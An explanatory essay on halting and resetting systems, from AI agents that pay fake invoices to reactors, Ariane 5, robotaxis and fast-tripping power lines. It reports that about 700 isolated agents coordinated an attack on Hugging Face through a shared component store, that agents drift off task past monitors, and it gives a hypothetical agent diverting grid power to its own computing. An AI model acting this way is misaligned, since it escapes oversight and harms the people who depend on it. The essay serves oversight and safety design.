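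Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt an agent. The table applies them to this example.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can continue after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The company that provides the model | The program can carry out requests that the model has already made |
| The tool interfaces, through which the program reaches the bank and other services | The wholesaler | The program can retry, or find another tool that does the same job |
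| The agent program's server | The wholesaler or its cloud provider | A sub-agent on another server keeps going, and somebody can start the program again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The company that provides the model | The program keeps running, with its earlier requests still in progress |
| The chips that run the model | The chip maker or a regulator | The program keeps running if it is on other machines |
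| The power supply | The electricity company or data center | Everything outside the building keeps running, including the bank's computers |

After any of these halts, the bank still has the order for $40,000 and can release the money at four o'clock without the model, the program or the wholesaler's electricity. The manager has to call the bank to stop the payment.

She has nearly six hours to do so because this bank holds the payment. With an instant transfer, the money would probably have gone before she noticed. Perez suggests that the law should require a delay before certain actions become final, so that transfers are held before settlement, deleted files stay recoverable and messages are held before release. He would limit this to actions whose possible harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

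Some developers want to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop it. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which would group an agent's actions so that somebody could reverse each group together. That could work well for the wholesaler's own records, but changing the invoice back from "paid" to "unpaid" would not recover money from a fraudster's account.

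The halts also differ in how many other people they affect. The provider could refuse requests from this one agent, while shutting down the model's servers would cut off other customers too. A power cut would stop everything on the same supply and might corrupt the logs that the manager needs. Halting the chips is hardly practical at present, since export controls govern who can acquire them, not what they do once running. For a single misbehaving agent, the wholesaler would do best to start with the tool interfaces and the program's server, which it can reach without the model provider's help.

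### What a full lock-out needs

The manager now wants the agent to stay stopped until she understands why it paid a fake invoice, but there is no standard procedure for her to follow. Bengio and colleagues list several of the necessary steps, such as revoking credentials and ending background tasks, but only as a subject for future work on retiring agents.

She should begin with the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to accounts. If the bank revokes them, a copy of the program she has overlooked can no longer use them to send payments. Changing a password may not be enough, because many services issue a temporary digital pass at login that stays valid for some time, and the bank has to cancel that too.

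Revoking the agent's access is harder if it uses the clerk's login, because the clerk would lose access too, just when the wholesaler needs somebody to make the genuine payments by hand. The bank's records also wouldn't distinguish the clerk's orders from the agent's. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized. An agent with its own account is easier to limit and to suspend.

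Suspending the agent may not stop work it has already queued. If the payment scheduled for the next morning is in the wholesaler's own scheduling software, it could run without another request from the model. If the agent has already lodged it with the bank, the bank has to cancel it. An agent that has been working for a week may have left tasks in a dozen places, and the manager can cancel only those she can find.

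Stopping the first agent doesn't necessarily stop its sub-agents, such as the one emailing suppliers. The only list of them may be in the memory of the program she is about to shut down, so the wholesaler needs to keep a register somewhere else. The July attack on Hugging Face involved many more agents. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. They communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant only to read. Perez regards this channel as another place to intervene, in addition to his original six. Cutting it would have made it harder for the agents to coordinate, though each could have carried on by itself.

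A process supervisor such as Kubernetes may restart the suspended agent automatically, or the clerk may open a new session without knowing about the suspension. To prevent this, the wholesaler can store a record of the suspension and have the software that launches agents check it before every launch. The record must survive a restart, like the non-volatile latch on a boiler, and only the manager should be able to clear it.

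Finally, the manager needs the logs, which some ordinary security measures could destroy. Tencent Cloud runs each agent session in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and clears the memory when the session ends so that anything harmful the agent has picked up doesn't affect the next session. Clearing the memory could also erase the evidence of what went wrong, unless the system has copied the logs somewhere the agent cannot change them.

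If the manager shuts down the program first, she may lose its record of scheduled payments and sub-agents. She would do better to call the bank, have a technician freeze the program with its memory intact, copy what it contains, and then shut everything down. She should probably skip the copying if the agent is still doing damage that she can't block any other way.

### Restricting an agent in stages

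Some engineers object that a complete suspension is too disruptive when people depend on the agent. A hospital might use an agent to assign beds and arrange transport between wards. If a monitor detects the agent making an odd request to the pharmacy database, suspending the agent could leave dozens of patients waiting while staff do this work by hand.

Bengio and colleagues report that developers are moving away from a choice between letting an agent run and killing it. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework instead uses a "containment ladder". The first step limits how often the agent can use its tools. For a more serious anomaly, the framework isolates sensitive resources, and only in critical cases does it use a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. The hospital could block the agent from the pharmacy database while it went on assigning beds. A person may also be able to correct an agent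 without stopping it. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can redirect its approach in the middle of a task.

Stages are especially useful when warnings come early but are uncertain. Perez cites a study of agents that drift from their task through a series of small, reasonable-looking steps. A simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A hospital couldn't practically suspend its agent at every such warning, but it could slow the agent down while somebody checked.

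The weakness of this approach is that a partly restricted agent can still act. The designers of the stages have to know which permissions are dangerous. An agent without access to the pharmacy database, for example, may still be able to email a pharmacist. Stages also take time. If the wholesaler's agent is slowed from one payment a second to one a minute, it can still send 30 in half an hour. If an agent can move money, it would be safer to block its payments at the first serious warning and let it continue with work that is easy to correct.

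Staged restriction can be combined with an operator-only reset. The hospital's software could reduce the agent's permissions automatically but require a named person to restore them. Without that rule, an agent that behaved well for ten minutes might regain access to the pharmacy database even though nobody had found out why it made the odd request.

Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service when they lose an AI system. The hospital would need enough staff and paper records to keep triaging patients. That would cost money every year, but the staff would be less reluctant to suspend the agent.

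After an alert, OpenAI's responders reportedly pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so they stop it even if they are still unsure. Without such a deadline, the agent could keep working through hours of investigation because nobody felt sure enough to interrupt it. However, the rule will also stop some harmless work when an alert is difficult to explain.

An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could still take 180 in the half hour before the deadline. The rule therefore suits alerts where the likely harm builds up slowly, or where other controls already limit what the agent can do. A deadline also puts responders under pressure to declare a false alarm as time runs out, so it matters what evidence they need to do so.

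### When the model stops itself

In August 2025, Anthropic gave its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer chat service. It intended this for rare, extreme cases, such as a user who keeps asking for sexual content involving children. The model should first try several times to redirect the conversation, unless the user has asked it to end the chat. Anthropic did this mainly because it was concerned about the possible welfare of the model, which had shown what the company called apparent distress in such conversations during testing. By January 2026, Anthropic had extended the ability to Claude Code.

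As announced in 2025, the stop prevented the user from sending any more messages in a conversation that Claude had ended. The user could still start a new conversation immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This frees the model from one abusive exchange, and the user loses little if Claude ends a conversation by mistake. But it does little to prevent a determined person from trying the same request again. A company that wanted to prevent that would have to suspend the user's account, which is a decision for the service, not the model.

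Anthropic also addresses this in its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document about how the model should think and behave. Claude should stop helping altogether and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has taken control of the model from its legitimate overseers. For example, a thief might have stolen its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or an employee might be training it without authorization. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, try to copy itself elsewhere, or resist being shut down or retrained.

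This could be useful where an outside stop is impossible. Once a thief runs the model on his own computers, Anthropic can no longer revoke its credentials or switch off its servers, and the model's refusal may be the only obstacle left. But this safeguard is weak because it depends on the model detecting the theft and acting as Anthropic intended. The thief could open a new session that contains no sign of the theft, or retrain the model until it complies. The same instruction also lets someone try to cause a spurious trip by persuading a properly supervised model that its supervisors are impostors.

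When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations, it told Claude not to do so when users might be at risk of harming themselves or others. A California bill proposed almost the opposite.

### California's PAUSE Act

Companion chatbots are AI services that people talk to as they might to a friend. Twelve US states passed laws about them within eighteen months. According to Perez, each state requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid statements meant to discourage a user from taking a break, but none of the twelve states requires the chatbot to stop talking.

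Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's bill AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, would have added such a requirement in California, but it did not become law. The bill originally set a 20-minute pause. By the version of April 14, 2026, the pause would have lasted until a human moderator had reviewed the case in context and decided what to do. If a user made a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the company would have had to keep the chatbot from producing any conversation until then. The company could still have communicated with the user during the pause, but it could not have described the pause as a punishment.

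The change turned a stop that ended automatically into something close to an operator-only reset. A twenty-minute stop might be long enough for a sudden impulse to weaken, and it would require no staff. But the chatbot would come back afterward even if the user was still in danger. A moderator can read the conversation and, in principle, tell whether the user needs urgent help or was quoting a song.

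The argument for interrupting the chatbot is that a user can ignore a crisis-line number and carry on with the same conversation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had continued to discuss suicide methods with him. They asked the court to require ChatGPT to end such conversations automatically. If a chatbot is making a crisis worse, each further reply may add to the harm, and a pause prevents those replies even before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

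However, the pause would take away the chatbot when the user may have nobody else to talk to. A lonely user might feel rejected, however carefully the company worded its notice. Some users would switch to another chatbot, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. Others might learn which words cause a pause and avoid them, so the service would no longer detect when they were in danger. The arguments for and against the pause are both plausible. Whether it does more good than harm is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from one user to another.

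The most obvious burden for companies is the number of cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the same rate, a companion service with a million weekly users would have 1,500 such people. Suppose, for illustration, that its detector catches 90% of them on any one occasion and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Pausing after a single flag would stop the chatbot for about 1,350 people in danger and 5,000 who were not. At 15 minutes a case, moderators would need nearly 1,600 hours a week.

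Waiting for a second expression could reduce this greatly. If the detector's errors were independent, only about 25 people would be wrongly flagged twice, compared with more than 1,200 flagged correctly, and the reviews would take about 310 hours a week. But the errors may not be independent. A novelist writing a suicide scene could set off the detector twice in an evening, like the historian whose questions keep triggering a chatbot's filter. Waiting also delays the response to someone whose first message was already an emergency.

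Relying on a moderator would create other problems. Employees would read some of users' most private messages. A company might also worry about its liability if a user came to harm after a moderator restored the chatbot, which could make moderators slow to end a pause. And if moderators worked only during office hours, someone who triggered a pause on Friday evening could be without the chatbot until Monday.

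Perez objects that the bill would have kept the decision inside the company, because it defined a human moderator as the company's employee or agent. The moderator would have been someone other than the current user or the system, but would still have worked for a business that earns money when people keep talking to its chatbot.

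## Whether the stopped state is safe

A system may wait hours or days for its reset, so its stopped state has to stay harmless for that long. A stopped conveyor is harmless, but many other systems are not safe simply standing still, and their designers have had to find something else for them to do while they wait.

### Shutting down a plant in order

A chemical reactor may contain material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. Perez points out that cutting the power or closing a valve without accounting for this can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

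Suppose a tank holds a reaction that gives off heat. A pipe feeds in one ingredient, a stirrer mixes it, and cooling water runs through a jacket around the tank. If the feed, stirrer and cooling water all stop at once, the ingredient already in the tank keeps reacting, but the water no longer carries the heat away. Reactions usually speed up as they get hotter, so the pressure can rise until the tank vents or bursts.

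Engineers therefore fix the order in advance. The feed stops first, while the stirrer and the cooling water keep running until the contents have finished reacting and cooled down. Engineers also choose what each valve does when it loses power. Springs can close the feed valve and open the cooling valve, so that a blackout leaves them in the same positions as a planned shutdown. The stirrer's motor needs power, so some plants give it a backup supply or keep a chemical ready that stops the reaction.

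US safety rules for hazardous processes require written procedures for an emergency shutdown and assign the work to "qualified operators". Perez adds that when a federal court halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, its order cannot bar the people needed to shut the operation down "in a safe and orderly manner". Without this exception, an order to clear the site could leave nobody to cool a reactor.

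Some plants need active protection long after they stop. When a nuclear reactor shuts down, the chain reaction ends within seconds, but the fuel still gives off about 6% or 7% of the heat it produced at full power, falling to about half a percent a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and 15 the next day. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power needed to cool them, and three cores melted.

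### Ariane 5's guidance units

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two guidance units that shut themselves down. Each unit measured the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a spare.

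The error arose in a routine that aligned the units before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On the older Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, which let the launch team resume a briefly interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature but inherited the software.

The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value no longer fit. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They thought the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

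The specification required the unit to respond to any software exception by reporting a failure, saving the details in non-volatile memory and shutting down its processor. The spare shut down first and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket began to break up less than three seconds after the shutdowns.

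No reset could have helped, because a unit that has shut down in flight can't easily recalculate its orientation. Shutting down is a reasonable response to a random hardware fault, since the faulty unit stops sending bad data and a healthy spare takes over. The board found that the designers had planned only for such faults. A software error affects every unit that runs the software, so here the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working.

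The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and that engineers consider confining an exception to the task in which it occurs. The second recommendation seems safer. If the alignment routine alone had stopped, the rocket would have lost nothing it needed. Data from a faulty sensor can be worse than none, as happened later with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, so any computer that receives doubtful data must be able to identify it as doubtful.

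### Spacecraft that wait for instructions

A spacecraft can't switch everything off either. If its solar panels drift away from the Sun, its battery runs down, its equipment freezes and its radio goes silent. Engineers therefore give it a safe mode. After a serious fault, the onboard computer stops the scientific work but keeps the heaters, the radio and basic steering running. A solar-powered craft also turns its panels toward the Sun. The spacecraft keeps operating this way until controllers on the ground find the fault and send the commands to resume, so the reset is operator-only.

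NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had overloaded, and the ground lost contact for about 80 minutes while the probe switched to its backup computer. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way. Controllers restored normal operations on July 7, and the probe missed some minor observations.

A similar wait during the flyby would have ruined the mission, because the probe was traveling at about 14 kilometers per second and could not stop or turn back. So for the days around the closest approach, engineers had programmed an "encounter mode", in which the probe would try to handle a fault itself and return to its schedule of observations instead of waiting for help.

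A spacecraft entering orbit around a planet presents the same problem, because it will fly past if it doesn't slow down in time. In December 2010 the Japanese probe Akatsuki cut its engine about two and a half minutes into a planned 12-minute burn because it had started to turn out of position. It entered safe mode, missed Venus, and circled the Sun for five years before a second attempt succeeded. But overriding the stop might not have saved the first attempt, because investigators concluded that a faulty valve had restricted the engine's fuel supply and probably damaged the engine.

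### Robotaxis that stop in traffic

A self-driving car that can't safely continue its trip should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition." A parking space is usually a good place to stop. In moving traffic, the car may have to choose between stopping where it is and driving farther to get out of the way, and either choice can be wrong.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as it would after many kinds of collision. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching about 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again.

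California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay in place after a similar crash. The company eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). The car's first stop was correct, and it should have stayed there until somebody had looked underneath.

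On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some waited at intersections because requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

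During San Francisco's December power outage, just over 800 Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site that covered a March 2026 city hearing on the outage. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for more than 2,500 cars in several cities, so even if all of them had been on duty, each would have had to cover about 36 cars.

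SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car in the way of a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m.

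Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution when one car does it and somebody answers within seconds. It worked badly when a single event caused hundreds of cars to request it at once. Ariane 5's spare guidance unit had the same weakness, because it protected only against faults that didn't affect both units.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the industry standard on levels of automation should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition, so that engineers can't count just any stop. On his reading, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car must reach a safe condition by itself. Smith also notes that some of the stalled robotaxis blocked others. Somebody may have to release such cars in the right order, which is difficult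 if the company's software treats each car separately.

During the outage, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving them information about regional power cuts so they can cross intersections where the signals are out with less hesitation. This change leaves more decisions to the car, and Waymo's account gives no figures on how well it works.

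California also changed its rules to require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules.

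Three days later, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026). Crowds and traffic caused the trouble this time, so better information about power cuts would probably not have helped.

In November 2026 Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm and paused the service at about 11 a.m. when streets flooded, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). At least two cars still stalled, one of them blocking an intersection, but a smaller fleet leaves fewer cars to rescue.

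An earthquake would be a harder test because it could bring down the phone networks as well as the traffic lights. A car that can only wait for a remote answer would then stay stopped until the network came back. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

### Surgical robots

A surgical robot can fail while its instruments are inside a patient. Its arms could tear tissue if they went limp. Arms that lock in place do no further damage, but the patient is still under anesthetic and may be bleeding.

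The da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, locks its arms when it detects a fault. The staff can clear some faults by pressing a button, while others require a restart. If the robot still doesn't work, they can open an instrument's jaws with a hand tool and remove the instrument. The surgeon then finishes the operation by conventional keyhole surgery or through a larger incision. Requiring a supervisor to reset the robot would make little sense, since the patient might not be able to wait.

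Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analyzed 10,624 reports of problems that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013. System errors made up about 5% of them. In 1,104 cases, or 10.4%, the surgical team interrupted the operation, with these results:

| What the team did | Share of all reports |
|---|---|
| Restarted the robot | 3.1% |
| Converted to an operation without the robot | 7.3% |
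| Rescheduled the operation | 2.5% |

The shares add up to more than 10.4% because some teams did more than one of these things, such as restarting the robot and then giving up on it. System errors and video problems together made up only 7.4% of the reports but accounted for 82% of the restarts and 59% of the conversions. These are shares of reported problems, and many problems go unreported, so they don't measure how often a robot fails during an operation. They suggest, though, that surgeons often rely on the fallback when a robot stops. The fallback works only if the surgeon can still operate without the robot, a skill that may fade in hospitals that use the robot for every case.

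### The infrastructure clause in SB 1047

A surgeon can take over by hand, but a hospital or water company that builds its work around an AI model may have no manual fallback if the model stops. California's SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". This meant they would have to stop training the model and stop running every copy and modified version under their control. When carrying out a shutdown, they would also have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

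The clause did not explain how to weigh that risk against the danger of leaving the model on. A developer may not know which of its customers run a power grid or an emergency call center, especially if they reach the model through another company's software. The weighing could also favor leaving a dangerous model on, because the case for keeping it running grows stronger as more people depend on it, and the developer earns money for as long as it runs. Without the clause, though, the bill would have required an off-switch without requiring developers to consider how using it would affect the people who relied on the model.

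Developers would have an easier choice if there were an option between running a model and shutting it down. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, which would have developers throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. Any of the six places where somebody can halt an agent could also be used to stop it partially.

After a shutdown, a developer could also send every request to a weaker model, so that a hospital's software would still get answers. Perez describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already did this for individual requests. A classifier diverted those that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a less capable model. But software built around one model may work badly with another, so the hospital would need to test the replacement beforehand.

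Few organizations seem prepared to shut down a running AI agent. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, which sells data-security products. In it, 79% said their organizations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. An organization that has never tested a shutdown is unlikely to know what stopping the agent would break.

Stopping the AI may also leave the damage in place. Perez describes a scenario in which an agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent wouldn't restart the plants. They would need days to recover, and people would have no other supply in the meantime.

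### Locking out into a reduced function

A system can safely stay stopped only if the stopped state remains harmless for longer than the slowest reset its designers can reasonably expect.

| System | How long a full stop stays safe | How long a reset or help may take |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor | Indefinitely | 45 minutes, if the supervisor is busy |
| Spacecraft | Until the power runs out or the equipment freezes | About three days for New Horizons |
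| Robotaxi in a traffic lane | Minutes at most, and less with an ambulance behind it | Over 50 minutes to reach Waymo by phone in one case |
| Ariane 5's guidance units | Less than three seconds | No reset was possible |

Only the conveyor meets this condition with everything switched off. For the others, the best option is usually to lock the system into a reduced function that it can sustain until help arrives. The latch then blocks the return to full operation. A spacecraft in safe mode may run its heaters for weeks, but it can't resume observations until ground controllers allow it. Many cars have a milder version for engine faults, which limits engine power so the driver can still reach a garage.

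The reduced function should leave out as little as possible beyond the failed part. Ariane 5 could have flown without the one routine that failed. California's regulators took the same approach in November 2026, when they ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after its cars had trouble in construction zones on Highway 101, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports. The cars could still use city streets.

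Running with reduced function works only if somebody knows which part has failed. After the Cruise collision, the software misjudged what had happened and based its decision to pull over on that mistake. When the fault may lie in the system's own judgment, the reduced function should depend on that judgment as little as possible. For an AI agent, fixed rules or trained people would then be a safer fallback than the same model with fewer permissions.

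The fallback must also survive whatever caused the stop. Fukushima's cooling needed power that the tsunami had cut, and Waymo's stalled cars needed help from staff who were busy with other stalled cars. Designers can look for this weakness by asking what would happen if every unit in the fleet switched to its reduced function at once.

Sometimes no stopped state is safe, as when a probe is braking into orbit. Designers then have to disable the lock-out for those minutes and accept the risk, which they can reduce by checking the system thoroughly beforehand, while it can still wait safely. Ariane 5, for example, waited on the launch pad for about an hour on the morning of its first flight until visibility improved. The inquiry board concluded that a realistic test of the guidance software, which could have been run months earlier, would have exposed the error that destroyed the rocket.

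## What false trips and slow resets cost

When a system can safely stay stopped, its designer still has to decide whether it should wait for a person. Four estimates are enough for a rough comparison of a lock-out with an automatic restart:

- *q* is the chance that the hazard is still present when the system would restart.
- *H* is the harm that restarting into the hazard would do.
- *D* is the cost of an hour's downtime.
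- *T* is the number of extra hours that a human reset takes.

The system should lock out when *q* × *H* is greater than *D* × *T*.

Suppose the conveyor in the packing hall trips at night, when the supervisor is at home and needs three hours to come in and reset it. Downtime costs $2,000 an hour, so waiting for her costs $6,000. If there is a 2% chance that the hazard remains, and restarting into it would do $500,000 of harm, an automatic restart costs $10,000 on average. The conveyor should therefore lock out. Small changes can reverse the answer:

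| Situation | *q* × *H* | *D* × *T* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | $10,000 | $6,000 | Lock out |
| *q* is 1% instead of 2% | $5,000 | $6,000 | Restart automatically |
| *q* is 1%, but someone on site can reset the belt in half an hour | $5,000 | $1,000 | Lock out |

In the original case, the two choices cost the same when *q* is 1.2%, and few companies could estimate it that precisely. If the belt had tripped 100 times and the hazard had never remained, *q* could still be 2%, because at that rate there is about a 13% chance of seeing 100 such trips in a row. A company would need about 250 of them in a row to be 95% confident that *q* was below 1.2%. Finding someone who can reset the belt sooner is probably easier than collecting that much evidence.

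*q* also rises with each failed retry, so a power line can reasonably reconnect itself after the first trip and lock out after the fourth.

The rule assumes that the supervisor finds every hazard, but inspections can fail, as the one after the first Therac-25 overdose at Tyler did. In the conveyor example, if she found only half of the remaining hazards, her visit would prevent $5,000 of harm on average and cost $6,000. A lock-out is worthwhile there only if she finds at least 60% of them.

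The owner pays for downtime, but a worker may bear much of the harm from a bad restart. An owner who expected to pay only half of the $500,000 would put the risk at $5,000 and choose the automatic restart. A company that a single bad restart could bankrupt has reason to be more cautious than the rule suggests, because the rule relies on averages.

### Letting sensors vote

A designer can reduce false trips by making a sensor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real hazards. Adding a second sensor doesn't remove this tradeoff. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains why, using the example of two safety valves placed one after the other on a pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency if the other fails, but either can also close by mistake, so false shutdowns are twice as likely as with one valve.

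With three sensors, the designer can require any two to agree before the system trips. A single faulty sensor then can't cause a trip or prevent one.

The standard approximations use four quantities. Suppose each sensor develops *f* = 0.02 silent faults a year, any of which would stop it from responding to a hazard, and technicians test the sensors every *I* = 1 year. Each sensor also gives *s* = 0.1 false alarms a year, and a repair takes *R* = 0.01 years, or about three and a half days.

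| What trips the system | Chance of missing a real hazard | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *fI* ÷ 2, or 1 in 100 | *s*, or one in 10 years |
| Either of two | (*fI*)² ÷ 3, or 1 in 7,500 | 2*s*, or one in 5 years |
| Two of three | (*fI*)², or 1 in 2,500 | 6*s*²*R*, or one in about 1,700 years |

The formula for one sensor divides by two because a silent fault starts, on average, halfway between tests. Under two-of-three voting, a false trip requires two false alarms. Any of the three sensors can give the first, at a rate of 3*s* a year. The probability that one of the other two gives a second before technicians repair the first is 2*sR*. Multiplying the two gives a false trip rate of 6*s*²*R* a year.

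On these figures, either-of-two voting catches the most hazards but doubles the false trips. Two-of-three voting almost eliminates false trips but requires buying and testing a third sensor. It misses three times as many hazards as either-of-two voting, though still far fewer than a single sensor.

The formulas behind the table treat sensor failures as independent, so they leave out common-cause failures, in which one fault affects several sensors at once. Frost might block a pipe that all three sensors share, or a technician might miscalibrate all three. Ariane 5 lost both of its guidance units to the same software error. Omitting these failures makes the extra sensors look much better than they are.

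If 5% of faults affected every sensor, two-of-three voting would produce a false trip about once in 180 years instead of once in 1,700. It would miss about one real hazard in 1,200, and either-of-two voting would miss about one in 1,600. Most of the remaining failures would come from the shared faults, so a fourth identical sensor would help little. Using sensors of different types, or having different people calibrate them, would help more. Shared faults would slightly reduce false trips under either-of-two voting because, as the safety consultancy exida points out, two sensors that fail together stop the plant once instead of twice.

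PTQ (2024), a magazine for refinery engineers, prints similar formulas to show how the arrangements differ, but warns readers not to use them for real calculations. A real design also has to account for the controller and the valves, which can fail even if the sensors vote correctly.

Voting also affects whether a lock-out makes sense. If a real hazard arises once a century, about one trip in eleven would be real with a single sensor, compared with nearly two-thirds of trips with two-of-three voting, even after allowing for shared faults. A trip is then much stronger evidence of danger, and trips are so rare that slow resets cause little downtime over the life of the plant. Better detection can therefore justify a stricter reset.

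IEC 61511, the process-safety standard, requires engineers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips for each protective function. Ye observes that engineers often ignore this requirement because they concentrate on missed hazards and because the standard provides no formula for false trips.

### California's fast-tripping power lines

The best large-scale evidence on these costs comes from Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies power to much of northern and central California and whose equipment has started some of the state's worst wildfires. In 2021 it began making its lines trip faster when the fire risk is high and stay off until crews have inspected them. According to PG&E's *Wildfire Safety Outages*, the settings cut the power within a tenth of a second of detecting a problem, such as a branch falling onto a line, and crews make any repairs before restoring it.

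Once a day, PG&E uses the weather to decide whether to enable the settings on each section of line. In the decision rule, *H* is much larger on a dry, windy day than after rain, so the same trip can warrant a lock-out on one day and an automatic restart on another.

The most recent detailed figures are in Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). Filsinger monitors PG&E's safety under a contract with the company, in consultation with the California Public Utilities Commission. The settings now cover 46,000 miles of line and about two million customers. The report's summary gives a 65% reduction in ignitions, while its body gives PG&E's figure of 69%. PG&E's figure compares days of elevated fire danger with similar days in 2018–2020, before the settings existed.

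This causes more outages for customers. RCRC (2023), which represents California's rural counties, counted nearly 2,400 fast-trip outages in 2022. Some circuits lost power 20 times that year, and many had widespread outages of 16 hours or more. Filsinger found that the yearly number of outages stayed fairly stable through 2025, but the average number of customers affected fell by 15% over the past few years, partly because PG&E installed switches that isolate shorter sections of line. Average duration fell by 29%. In 2025, customers who lost power in a fast-trip outage waited an average of 137 minutes to get it back.

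Leaving out days with major events, outages from all causes left the average PG&E customer without power for 96 minutes in 2015, 276 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. Filsinger attributes the long rise partly to the fast-trip settings and to planned shutoffs in dangerous weather, and partly to PG&E moving money from reliability projects to fire prevention.

### How far to trust the estimate

The figures of 65% and 69% may overstate the settings' effect, because PG&E was also burying lines, covering wires and cutting back trees. Its weather-adjusted ignition rate on high-risk days had been falling steadily since 2017, four years before PG&E introduced the settings. Some of the drop from the 2018–2020 average would probably have happened without them.

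The unadjusted counts also vary a lot from year to year. From 2018 to 2020, PG&E's equipment started an average of 138 fires a year that spread more than a meter in the districts with the highest fire threat. It started 95 in 2024 and 58 in 2025, although the settings were in use in both years. Filsinger generally relied on the data PG&E provided and did not check all of it independently.

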